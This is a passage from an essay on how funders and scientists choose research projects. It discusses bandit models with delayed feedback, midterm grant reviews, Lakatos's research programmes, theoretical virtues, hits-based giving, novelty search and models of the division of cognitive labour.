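The order reverses when the verdict's accuracy falls below about 85 percent. If the verdict is uninformative, each project's reservation value is its expected value minus its cost, so the usual ranking returns. Trying the long shot first made sense because the searcher would recognize a big success and stop looking. Weitzman's argument for trying risky projects early is therefore much weaker for research that nobody can judge when it ends.

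Even a perfectly accurate evaluation of a project may come too late to guide the next choice. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies searchers who have to start projects in groups before they see earlier results. In its two-project example, starting both at once gives an average gain of 34, which is 1 less than trying them in the best order. Waiting for the first result is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the average gain by less than 1.

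### Repeated choices with late feedback

A funder who awards grants every year can learn from earlier rounds. Mathematicians study such situations as bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options whose average payoffs are unknown, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each choice yields a payoff and some information about that option. The usual measure of performance is again regret, here the gap between what the chooser earned and what the best single option would have earned. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) analyses a version in which the result of each choice arrives some rounds later.

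How much such delays matter depends on how stable the options are. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a term to regret when each option's odds stay fixed, but multiplies regret when payoffs can change arbitrarily. For a funder choosing between stable fields, this means roughly a one-time loss from choices made before results come in. If the fields keep changing, the losses continue. For changing payoffs, *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) derives a penalty that grows with about the square root of the total delay, so making every delay four times as long roughly doubles the penalty.

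These results assume that the length of a delay is unrelated to the outcome. In research, failures may appear quickly and successes late. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, gives an extreme example. One option succeeds half the time, but only its failures are reported. The other succeeds slightly less often, and all its results arrive after a long delay. A learner who averages the reports received so far sees only failures from the first option. One standard method of eliminating weak options very probably drops it, even though it is the better option.

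Han's main remedy is to count every missing report as a complete success until it arrives. After a hundred tries of the first option, with about fifty failures reported and fifty results missing, the learner would correctly estimate its success rate at one half. But this rule also overestimates options that are merely slow to report, and in this example it leads the learner to spend far too long on the worse one. Other methods that Han proposes lose less.

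No method can reliably choose the better of two options if they produce identical reports and differ only in whether the results that never arrive are successes. The learner observes nothing that distinguishes them, so for any method, there are cases in which its losses keep growing in proportion to the number of choices. A funder is in this position if no one ever traces the most valuable effects of one field back to it.

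Funders can sometimes learn about a project without funding it, for example by reading other people's results or commissioning a review. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models someone who can back one project while investigating another and never sees the payoffs while deciding. In an ordinary bandit problem, the chooser can settle permanently on the worse project. If the chooser can devote even some attention to the project they aren't backing, they end up with the better one in the long run. It can be best to investigate the project that looks worse, because good news about it would change the decision. However, the model assumes that conclusive news about each project eventually arrives, and research that is judged late often lacks such news.

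### Early signals

If the final outcome arrives late, the funder can try to predict it from earlier results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Waiting 60 days for each result would have made learning very slow, but judging by first-day clicks would have favored the wrong shows.

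Their method starts with older podcasts that have the full 60 days of data and learns how listening in the early days relates to the total. When a new show appears, the system predicts its total, then updates the prediction and its uncertainty every day. In a live test, recommendations that used the early signals did significantly better than those that didn't, and Spotify adopted the method.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much the early signals add to what the fully observed older results already show about the final reward. If they add nothing, the guarantee for their method is no better than the standard one for delayed feedback. Spotify could learn which signals to trust because it had many complete records, each only two months long. A research funder would need records covering decades, and the papers that went uncited for fifty years suggest that early signals work worst for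 unusual research.

### Funding with a midterm review

Many grants have a review halfway through, after which the funder can raise or cut the budget. Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, studies how a funder should use this review when only the researcher knows how good the project is. The funder wants to match funding to quality both before and after the review, while the researcher always wants more money. The review is either good or bad, and better projects are more likely to get a good one. At the start, the researcher states the project's quality, and the funder commits to amounts that depend on that statement and on the review.

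In Liu's main example, a project's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and its chance of a good review equals its quality. The best scheme for two such projects is as follows.

| Quality | Funding before the review | After a good review | After a bad review | Average after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

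The better project gets more at first, but after the review it gets less than a weaker project with the same result. This gives researchers no reason to exaggerate. If the researcher with the weaker project claimed a quality of 0.75, they would get 0.10 more at the start and 0.10 less after the review, whatever its result. Their expected total is 0.90 whether or not they lie. The better project still gets more on average in the second period, because it is more likely to have a good review.

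Liu proves that some of this holds much more generally. Better projects get more funding before the review and less after a bad review. After a good review, better projects may get more or less, although under mild conditions the very best get less than those just below them. The funder also matches funding to quality better before the review than after it, despite knowing more afterwards, because the prospect of the review makes researchers' initial statements believable.

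The model depends on researchers knowing how good their projects are, but Penzias and Wilson could not have told a funder how important the noise in their antenna was. It also depends on the review favouring better projects. If the best work in a field tends to look unimpressive at the halfway point, the scheme would cut that work the most.

### Exploration in scientific laboratories

*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo 2022) provides some evidence on how much exploration helps in practice. It examines large laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, with $1.3 billion from an NIH programme that ran from 2000 to 2015. Each protein was a separate project, and the laboratories recorded every trial. They attempted 335,553 proteins, and 98 percent of trials failed. They tried 71 percent of the proteins only once and fewer than 4 percent more than ten times, as one would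 expect if they were sampling widely to find the promising ones.

Zhuo modelled the four largest laboratories as if they scored each protein by its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as trials accumulate. This model predicted their choices far better than the alternatives Zhuo tried. When Zhuo simulated the laboratories without the bonus, they produced 51 percent fewer structures and received 57 percent fewer citations.

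These figures come from simulations, so their accuracy depends on the model. The laboratories could also learn from their trials unusually easily, because each one either produced a publishable structure or failed at an identifiable stage. It was harder to tell whether the structures were worth having. The laboratories explored efficiently for the target they were given, but by 2008 biologists were arguing that the programme neglected medically important proteins, and in 2009 the NIH changed its priorities.

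AI research agents can choose experiments in a similar way. *JANUS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares proposals in pairs before running any of them. It judges which would improve the result more, which would better reduce uncertainty about what to try next, and which would open up more useful follow-up work. It then averages the three scores, with weights that depend on recent progress and the remaining budget. The system outperformed earlier agents on a set of machine learning research tasks. In these tasks, too, each experiment gets a score soon after it finishes.

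### When to stop

Money that a funder has spent and can't recover is a sunk cost, and it should play no part in the decision to continue. Under Weitzman's rule, the searcher compares the best result so far with the prospects of the untried projects and ignores what the search has already cost.

A funder that ignores sunk costs should sometimes finish a project that it shouldn't have started. Suppose a project would cost 10 in total and be worth 6 when finished. Once the funder has spent 7, finishing costs only 3 more, so it should continue unless that 3 would buy more elsewhere. Continuing may look like an attempt to justify past spending, even when the funder is only comparing the remaining cost with the value of finishing.

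A lack of success is harder to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a researcher who can't tell whether an approach failed because it was wrong or because the problem is hard. Suppose an approach has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds within a year 90 percent of the time on an easy problem and 10 percent of the time on a hard one. A year of failure then lowers the chance that the approach is sound to 33 percent. If a second approach also fails, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the first was sound rises to 38 percent. If a third fails, it rises to 41 percent.

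Wu shows that the best policy is therefore to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A researcher who knew the difficulty would never go back. Wu also considers an entrepreneur who depends on an investor and receives only a share of any success. The entrepreneur spends too long on each approach, so outside funding can lead to too much persistence as well as too little.

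The main objection to working in stages is that it kills research that matures slowly. A funder who reviews every project after three years will favour work that shows results by then, and researchers who know this will propose such work.

Defenders can reply that a lack of early signs of success should count against a project only to the extent that a good project would have shown some by that point. Suppose 30 percent of projects in each of two fields are good, and bad projects never show signs of success. In the fast field, 90 percent of good projects show signs within three years, so a project that has shown none by then has only a 4 percent chance of being good. In the slow field, only 20 percent of good projects show signs in that time, so a project that has shown none still has a 26 percent chance. A funder who applies the same deadline to both fields is misreading the evidence.

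The reply is right in principle, but the funder has to know how quickly good projects in each field show signs of success. If funders have always stopped projects that showed no such signs after three years, there are no records of what those projects would have produced in year ten. Supporters of any stalled project can also say it is merely slow. *Selling Science* discusses the International Space Station, which costs well over $2 billion a year to run, and quotes NASA's admission that "we may not know what will be the most important discovery" to come from it. Unless someone specifies a sign of success in advance, a lack of results would never count as evidence against the station.

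Funders can reduce this problem by writing down at the start what a good project should have shown by each review, and by letting a few projects that have shown little continue past the deadline to see how they turn out. Until they have such records, they must judge whether unfinished work still looks promising. The philosopher Imre Lakatos considered a similar question about when scientists should abandon a whole research programme.

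## Judging promise instead of success

Lakatos thought that philosophers of science should judge a series of related theories, which he called a research programme, instead of judging each theory alone as they had been doing. Scientists often spend decades on such a series. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Newton's laws of motion and gravity, for example, were the hard core of a programme in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and adjusted the belt by supposing that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found the planet, Neptune, close to its calculated position.

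According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something that earlier theories and rival programmes did not, and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise the programme is degenerating. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised country. When it took place in Russia instead, Marxists explained the failure after the event, and Lakatos complained that they had never predicted anything surprising that came true.

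### Why the verdict needs hindsight

A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines astronomers testing a theory of gravity on distant satellites detectable only by radio telescope. If the satellites aren't where the theory predicts, the fault may lie in the theory of gravity or in the theory of radio optics used to work out their positions. Lakatos concludes that a failed test shows something needs revising but isn't enough reason to drop the theory.

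Scientists who change the protective belt can't be sure beforehand that the change will succeed. Mercury, like Uranus, strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers again proposed an unseen planet. They called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but never found it. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Astronomers had used the same reasoning to find Neptune, and only the searches showed that it worked in one case and not the other.

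Programmes can also recover after doing badly for years. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in intelligence test scores. He judged that the one based on environment was degenerating compared with the one based on heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain this difference, so the environmental programme took the lead.

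Lakatos refused to forbid work on a degenerating programme because it might recover. Urbach's case shows that recoveries happen, but not that they happen often enough to justify funding such programmes. Nobody knows how common recoveries would be, partly because a programme that loses all its supporters gets no chance to recover.

### How long to wait

In his essay *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend objected that a standard allowing scientists to wait for a project to recover is no use as guidance unless it includes a time limit. Yet any limit would be arbitrary, because scientists who may wait ten years could just as reasonably wait eleven.

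The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection as a dilemma. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. If nobody ever has to stop, calling a programme degenerating has no consequences, and the standard is hard to distinguish from having no standard.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. A philosopher can judge how well a programme has done so far without telling anyone whether to continue it. Scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they keep an honest public record of its failures. But in a 1971 essay Lakatos wrote that journal editors should refuse papers that merely restate such a programme's position or explain away the evidence against it, and that research foundations should refuse to fund it.

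The distinction between appraisal and advice answers part of the objection. A weather forecast is useful even though it doesn't include advice to carry an umbrella. An honest record of failed predictions likewise helps a funder decide what to do next.

The remark about editors and foundations is harder to defend because it is plainly advice, which brings back the problem Lakatos was trying to avoid. A foundation that followed it in 1974 would have stopped funding environmental research on intelligence, thirteen years before Flynn's result. Scientists whom nobody will fund or publish are free to continue only in private and at their own expense. A narrower, more reasonable rule would let a funder refuse proposals that only explain away past failures, while still considering proposals from the same programme that would test a new prediction.

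In *Method or Madness?* (1976), Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, argued that a standard for judging programmes should guide the scientific community rather than individual scientists. The community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, but any one scientist may reasonably work on a degenerating one. The standard still has content, since a community in which everyone worked on the degenerating programme would violate it. It also allows some scientists to keep working on that programme, and they might revive it.

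Musgrave's reply is useful to a national science agency, which decides for a whole community, but much less useful to a scientist choosing what to do next, because it permits either choice. Musgrave also doesn't say how much effort "most" is, or who should work on the less promising programme. He later co-wrote the encyclopedia's article on Lakatos, which mentions this attempt and still calls the problem open.

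Feyerabend's claim that any time limit is arbitrary is too strong, however, because it ignores opportunity cost. Suppose a stalled programme would be worth 100 if it recovered, and another five-year grant has a 6 percent chance of reviving it. The grant is worth 6 on average, so under the stopping rules already described, the funder should stop if the money could do more elsewhere. But the funder can't get the 6 percent estimate from a record of past failures alone, so deciding whether to continue requires some view of how promising the programme still is.

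### Worth believing and worth pursuing

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists judge a theory. In the context of acceptance, they ask whether the evidence is good enough to treat the theory as true, and in the context of pursuit, they ask whether it deserves more work. Scientists may have good reason to work on a theory that they don't believe. Economists and physicists do this whenever they study a deliberately oversimplified model to see what follows from it.

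Laudan proposed judging whether a theory is worth pursuing by how fast it has recently been solving problems. *Rationally warranted promise* gives a counterexample. Physicists made rapid progress with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from 1915 until the late 1920s. Work on it then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when it revived spectacularly. By Laudan's measure, it wasn't worth pursuing during the stagnation. But a field can also progress slowly because few people work on it, and then its slow progress is poor evidence of what more work would achieve.

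Duerr and Fischer prefer an older idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called for an "economy of research". Peirce observed that scientists can think of far more hypotheses than they can test, because testing each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". They should therefore choose which to test as they would choose an investment, by weighing what they might learn against the resources the test would use. A hypothesis with a one in ten chance of being true might deserve testing before one with an even chance if the first takes a day to test and the second takes a year.

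This again raises the problem of estimating gains in knowledge. Duerr and Fischer rely on theoretical virtues (features that make a theory attractive, such as simplicity) instead of trying to quantify the gains. An evaluator can often judge whether an idea has these features, or is likely to develop them, before anyone knows whether it is right.

| Virtue | What it means | What it is supposed to indicate |
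|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The idea fits the evidence so far | Further empirical success |
| Explanatory power | It would explain important phenomena, preferably in depth | A large gain in understanding if the idea works |
| Unifying power | It connects phenomena that seemed unrelated | A common cause that would explain many things at once |
| Consistency and internal coherence | Its parts don't conflict, and they belong together | A theory that won't need arbitrary repairs |
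| External coherence | It fits with other established knowledge | A gain in understanding, and lower costs because researchers can borrow existing results |
| Fertility | It suggests new predictions and next steps | More discoveries, and less time spent wondering what to try |
| Simplicity | It has few assumptions or manageable mathematics | Mainly lower costs, because it is easier to develop and test |
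| Similarity to familiar ideas | Researchers already know how to handle something like it | Lower costs, because they can reuse their methods |

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether simple theories are more likely to be true. The economic view doesn't depend on the answer, because a simple theory is easier to work with even if its simplicity is no evidence for it. The greatest advantage of separating pursuit from acceptance is probably that we can treat several features as good reasons to spend a year on a theory, even though they are doubtful reasons to believe it.

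Scientists can still disagree about how much each virtue matters and whether a theory has it. Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but Einstein, unlike Bohr, thought it fitted badly with the rest of physics. Duerr and Fischer want evaluators to check the weight they give each virtue against examples of excellent science and their general views about how science works. When these conflict, the evaluator revises one or another until all three are consistent. Two careful evaluators may still reach different rankings, which Duerr and Fischer accept as reasonable disagreement.

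This procedure can make an evaluator's judgements consistent, but it doesn't show that the virtues predict success. The suggested examples, such as general relativity and the modern theory of evolution, are all successes. As with forecasts of a project's value, a proper test would have to include failures. Until someone runs one, the virtues are more convincing as signs that an idea will take few resources to work on than as signs that it will succeed, since it is easier to see why a simple or familiar idea would need fewer resources.

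This account is also limited for funders because the only resource it considers is the mental effort of an idealised scientist. Duerr and Fischer leave money and equipment, which funders have to provide, for later work.

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa proposed in 2022 to start instead with how someone could legitimately criticise a pursuit. They treat pursuit as governed by obligations and prohibitions that depend partly on what the scientists can do. A reviewer might object, for instance, that a team lacks the skills to answer its question. Grant reviewers already work in much this way, and applicants can learn from such objections what to fix.

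Duerr and Fischer object that criticism doesn't settle what to do when several projects compete, or when one project has both merits and faults. They also think capability is better understood as a cost, since a team without the right skills can acquire them at a price. The first objection is persuasive for a funder who must compare three acceptable proposals for one grant. Criticism is more useful earlier, for removing proposals when a serious complaint against them has no answer.

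### Promising experiments

Several experiments can address the same theory, so a funder who has chosen a promising theory still has to choose among them. *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (Fischer, 2026) extends the economic view to this choice. A funder can expect to learn more from an experiment if it separates the signal from background noise, measures precisely, and relies on few speculative assumptions. Equipment that can respond to many different conditions also helps, because it may pick up something unexpected, as Penzias and Wilson's antenna did.

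The signs of low cost are a simple design and continuity with earlier experiments. Continuity lets scientists reuse skills, equipment and organisations. Fischer cites an argument that the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for Texas, failed largely because its site had poor infrastructure and no existing accelerators.

These virtues often conflict. Shielding an experiment from noise usually makes it more complicated and expensive. Physicists at Fermilab, an American laboratory, measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon with unprecedented precision, but their experiment can't do anything else. Fischer suggests that precision matters more when scientists are testing a particular hypothesis, and that breadth matters more when they are exploring.

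Fischer's account works best for comparing experiments that address the same question, such as two designs for a particle collider. For experiments in very different fields, Fischer concedes, "there may simply be no meaningful comparison" of their value to knowledge. A small experiment may be simpler and cheaper than a collider, but this doesn't make it more worthwhile if it answers a different question. The virtues could help someone choose between two ways of studying how a worm repairs its nerves, but not with the many funding decisions that involve very different projects, such as the opening example's choice between the worm study, the microscope and the drug trial.

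### The case of dark energy

Even when every approach addresses the same problem, comparing their virtues may not show which is most promising. Wolf and Duerr (2024), in *Promising Stabs in the Dark*, examine dark energy. Astronomers have found that certain exploding stars are farther away than they would be if the universe contained only ordinary matter, dark matter and radiation. The usual interpretation is that the universe is expanding faster and faster. Dark energy is the name for whatever causes this, and it would make up about 70 percent of the universe's energy.

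Wolf and Duerr compare four approaches. The standard one uses the cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations that gives space a built-in tendency to expand. The second changes the equations of gravity, and Wolf and Duerr use one well-studied family of such theories to represent it. The third, called quintessence, adds a new field whose energy changes over time. The fourth keeps Einstein's equations, adds no new form of energy, and attributes the observations to the uneven distribution of matter, for example by placing the Earth inside a huge region that contains less matter than its surroundings.

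| Approach | Main attractions | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Simplest; already part of Einstein's theory; easy to test | Nobody can explain its value |
| Modified gravity | Keeps many of Einstein's principles; shows how gravity could differ from his theory | Unlimited choice of equations; much harder mathematics |
| Quintessence | Easy to model; may explain why matter and dark energy now have similar densities | Physicists have to choose the field's properties to fit the data |
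| Uneven matter | Needs no new form of energy; tests whether matter is evenly spread on large scales | Very complicated; fits poorly with other observations |

The drawbacks are hard to weigh because physicists disagree about how serious they are. Attempts to calculate the cosmological constant from quantum theory give a value so far from the observed one that a textbook calls it the "worst theoretical prediction in the history of physics". But Wolf and Duerr note that the calculation depends on a disputed interpretation of the constant that physicists don't have to accept. Much of quintessence's appeal would come from explaining why matter and dark energy have similar densities today, but some physicists doubt that this needs an explanation, because the densities have been similar for a substantial part of cosmic history.

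Wolf and Duerr conclude that no approach is clearly more worth pursuing than the others. They think the same kind of analysis does favour the mainstream view in two other disputes in cosmology, over dark matter and over whether the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. This shows that assessing a long list of virtues doesn't always produce a mixed result, but not that the method can find promise that most physicists have missed.

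They advise physicists to encourage alternatives, including unconventional ones, while testing the standard theory as severely as possible. Alternatives help with this testing by showing physicists where to look for failures of the standard theory. For example, the cosmological constant requires the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density to be exactly −1 at all times, while quintessence allows the ratio to change. In 2024, results from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, differed from the constant's prediction by about three standard errors.

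A funder in this position gains little by asking another panel to rank the four approaches, because the experts disagree mainly about how much each virtue matters, and more scoring won't change that. It can do better by looking for work that would be useful whichever approach is right. More precise measurements of whether dark energy changes over time are a good candidate, since a clear change would count against the standard theory. But Wolf and Duerr point out that many versions of quintessence could fit the same change, and that some of the decisive evidence may never be obtainable.

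The funder can still use the analysis of virtues to decide how to support each approach, even without ranking them. Wolf and Duerr value modified gravity mainly for what it teaches about testing Einstein's theory, and those lessons hold even if modified gravity is false. That is a reason to pay for a few theorists to work out its consequences, but not for an expensive instrument that would be useful only if it were true. Quintessence costs little to study because its mathematics is familiar, so it can deserve support even if it is unlikely to be right. The analysis doesn't determine how many approaches to support or how much money to give each one.

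## Keeping many approaches alive

The three highest-ranked projects aren't always the best three to fund together. If they are all versions of one idea and one fails, the others probably will too. Many economists and philosophers therefore think a funder should choose a whole set of projects, or portfolio, and judge each project by what it adds to the others.

Two separate arguments support keeping many approaches alive. First, when a few projects produce most of the value, a funder has to pay for many failures to get one big success. Second, when nobody knows which approach to a goal is right, a single mistake can stop all progress if everyone is working on the favourite.

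### Paying for failures

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants that each cost 1. On average, 90 achieve nothing, nine are worth 3 each, and one is worth 300. These outcomes are heavy-tailed, because one success accounts for 92 percent of the total value of 327. A hundred safe grants worth 2 each would return only 200, even though none would fail.

Suppose the funder now demands strong evidence from applicants. It rejects 80 of the 90 projects that would have failed, but also the big success, which had little evidence behind it at the start. The share of grants that achieve something rises from 10 to 47 percent, but the average value of a grant falls from 3.27 to 1.42.

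Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, applied this reasoning to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation he co-founded. It would value a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths the same as one certain to prevent 500. It was even open to work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. Karnofsky thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who by one account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

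Karnofsky therefore rejected several rules that sound prudent, such as requiring strong evidence or following expert opinion, because they would screen out the biggest successes. He proposed asking how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it could do if it were misguided. He also proposed relying on people who know the field deeply. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still describes hits-based giving as central to its work.

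McCormick's success, like Rosenberg's inventions, was picked as an example because it turned out well. Karnofsky admits that a funder who gives this way will often look overconfident and may actually be overconfident. The funder could make a hundred grants without a big success and still not know whether it was. If each grant has a 1 in 100 chance of a big success, a hundred grants will produce none 37 percent of the time. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the grants in the example are worth less than they cost, and a hundred of them will produce none 90 percent of the time.

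Heavy-tailed returns are a reason to accept failure, but they don't by themselves justify funding a variety of approaches. If the total value is the sum of the grants' values, the funder should choose the grants with the highest expected value, even if they all test the same idea. Whether variety helps depends on how the approaches to a goal relate to one another.

### Stepping stones and the search for novelty

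Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that the steps leading to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so rewarding resemblance leads searchers into dead ends. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers outward and loosens only when they push them further in. The laser, for example, led to better telephone lines, though nobody trying to improve copper cables would have started with a beam of light.

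Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot. A program scored a population of these networks, copied the best ones with random changes, and repeated the process up to 250,000 times. One version scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. Another used novelty search, which scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. The score for a finishing point x was

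novelty(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k,

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that had been novel in their time. The program ignored the exit, except to check whether a robot had reached it.

| How the program scored robots | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
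| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, some dead ends lie near the exit, and the real route first leads away from it. If the program scores robots by how close they finish to the exit, a robot stuck in one of these dead ends outscores one that is partway along the real route, so the program discards the more promising robot. Scoring by novelty avoids this because a dead end stops earning points after a few robots have finished there. Robots must then finish somewhere new to score well, and eventually one reaches the exit.

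A search for novelty could wander forever in a large enough space. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls so that robots could leave the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

They reply that the search can still work when the number of possible behaviours is huge. They went back to the enclosed maze and recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search did about as well as before. They suggest this is because the program began with simple networks and gradually added to them. Aimless wandering usually takes a more complicated network than a regular route does, so the program tried the regular routes first.

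This answers only part of the objection. The robots had more ways to differ, but the walls still limited where they could go. Research is more like the open maze, because a scientist can always produce something new and unimportant. Lehman and Stanley accept that some spaces are too vast for their method and warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

The method also depended on people knowing which differences mattered. When Lehman and Stanley counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the exit, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Funders also may not recognise a valuable result for decades, whereas a program can detect immediately that a robot has reached the exit.

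Abandoning the goal may not be necessary. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports solving such misleading problems by splitting the objective into parts and selecting candidates on those parts, without deliberately maintaining diversity. This method requires someone who knows how to divide the goal. Both results count only against relying on a single measure of progress.

### Why researchers crowd together

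Researchers can all choose the same approach even if they all see the goal clearly. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In 1787, chemists are choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. On the evidence, the phlogiston theory has a 0.51 probability of being right and Lavoisier's has 0.49, until an experiment reverses the two figures. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, the whole profession switches theories almost at once, and at any time nobody is working on the other theory, even though it is nearly as likely to be right.

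Suppose exactly one of the two theories is right, the favourite has a 51 percent chance of being that one, and each team working on the right theory has a 50 percent chance of making the key discovery. If all ten teams work on the favourite, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 51 percent. If five teams work on each theory, it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. The chance of success is therefore nearly halved when every team picks the likelier theory.

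In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) looked for ways to prevent this. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) explains that Kitcher and later Michael Strevens showed that self-interest can spread scientists out in the best way. Suppose the first team to make the discovery wins a prize. If all ten teams work on the favourite, each has about a 5 percent chance of winning, while a team that switched to the rival would have a 24.5 percent chance. Teams will keep switching until there are five on each side.

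These models assume that scientists know each project's chances of success and how many others are working on it. They also assume that there is a single goal, such as finding the structure of DNA, and that reaching it a second time is worth little. Real incentives to leave a crowded project may be weaker, since the runners-up in the scientific races that Hill and Stein studied still got much of the credit.

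### Exploring a landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon wanted a model in which scientists don't know the chances in advance. They represented a research topic as a landscape. Each position is an approach (a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory), and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Their landscape had 10,201 positions and two hills, and the scientists started on the flat ground around the hills. Loners considered only their own last two positions, followers preferred positions that others had already tried, and mavericks avoided those positions.

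Groups of ten mavericks found both summits 99 percent of the time, in about 80 steps on average. Loners succeeded 95 percent of the time but typically took thousands of steps, and groups of ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills they explored from 17 to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this was partly because mavericks helped followers who were stuck. They concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks, assuming mavericks need more resources because they can't borrow other people's methods.

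*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) traced much of this to programming errors. Followers on flat ground were supposed to move to a visited position only if it was better, but the program also let them move to one that was equally good. Many therefore stepped back and forth between the same two positions forever. The loners stood still 98 percent of the time on flat ground. Correcting the errors changed the order.

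| Type of scientist | Groups of ten that found both summits | Share of the hills that groups of 100 explored in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | 100 percent | 67 percent |
| Mavericks | 75 percent | 37 percent |
| Followers | 79 percent | 23 percent |

Mavericks no longer helped followers either. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills by themselves and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them.

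The correction undermines the claim that science needs a mixture of temperaments, but it does much less to weaken the claim that scientists should work on different things. Alexander and colleagues separate these two claims and say that they don't reject the division of scientific labour itself. Ten identical teams split between two theories of combustion, for example, vary in their projects but not in their temperaments.

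The landscape model also assumes that research costs nothing, that everyone agrees on what is important, and that each visit reveals an approach's true importance. The last assumption is a serious problem when a project's value becomes clear only later. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks could avoid a summit for a very long time if an earlier visitor had underrated it.

Later work suggests that the results depend heavily on how the model is built. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could alter those results considerably. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built a different landscape model in which a division of labour helps unless scientists are too inflexible in choosing topics and too ignorant of work unlike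 their own. Because the models disagree this much, a funder can't use them to work out the right number of mavericks.

### Settling too early

Fast communication can also reduce variety. Zollman (2007) found in computer simulations that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

Suppose an old treatment is known to work for half of patients, and a new one would work for 60 percent. Three laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients, and each laboratory drops it if it worked for fewer than half of the patients whose results that laboratory has seen. If the laboratories share their results, there is a 10 percent chance that they all drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If they don't share, each has a 17 percent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is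 only 0.5 percent. A laboratory that continues can later persuade the others to try the treatment again.

However, secrecy lowers the chance that all three laboratories are still using the better treatment after the first round, from 90 percent with sharing to 58 percent without. Zollman's simulations likewise showed a trade-off between how reliable a community is and how quickly it reaches the right answer.

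Medical researchers may have made this kind of mistake with stomach ulcers. According to the usual account, which *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines, they gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, mainly because a large mid-twentieth-century study suggested that the stomach contained no bacteria. The idea later returned and proved correct.

The risk that sharing leads everyone to drop the better treatment depends on how hard the question is. It falls from 10 percent to below 0.1 percent when each laboratory has 100 patients instead of ten. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) therefore describes Zollman's result as holding under certain modelling conditions.

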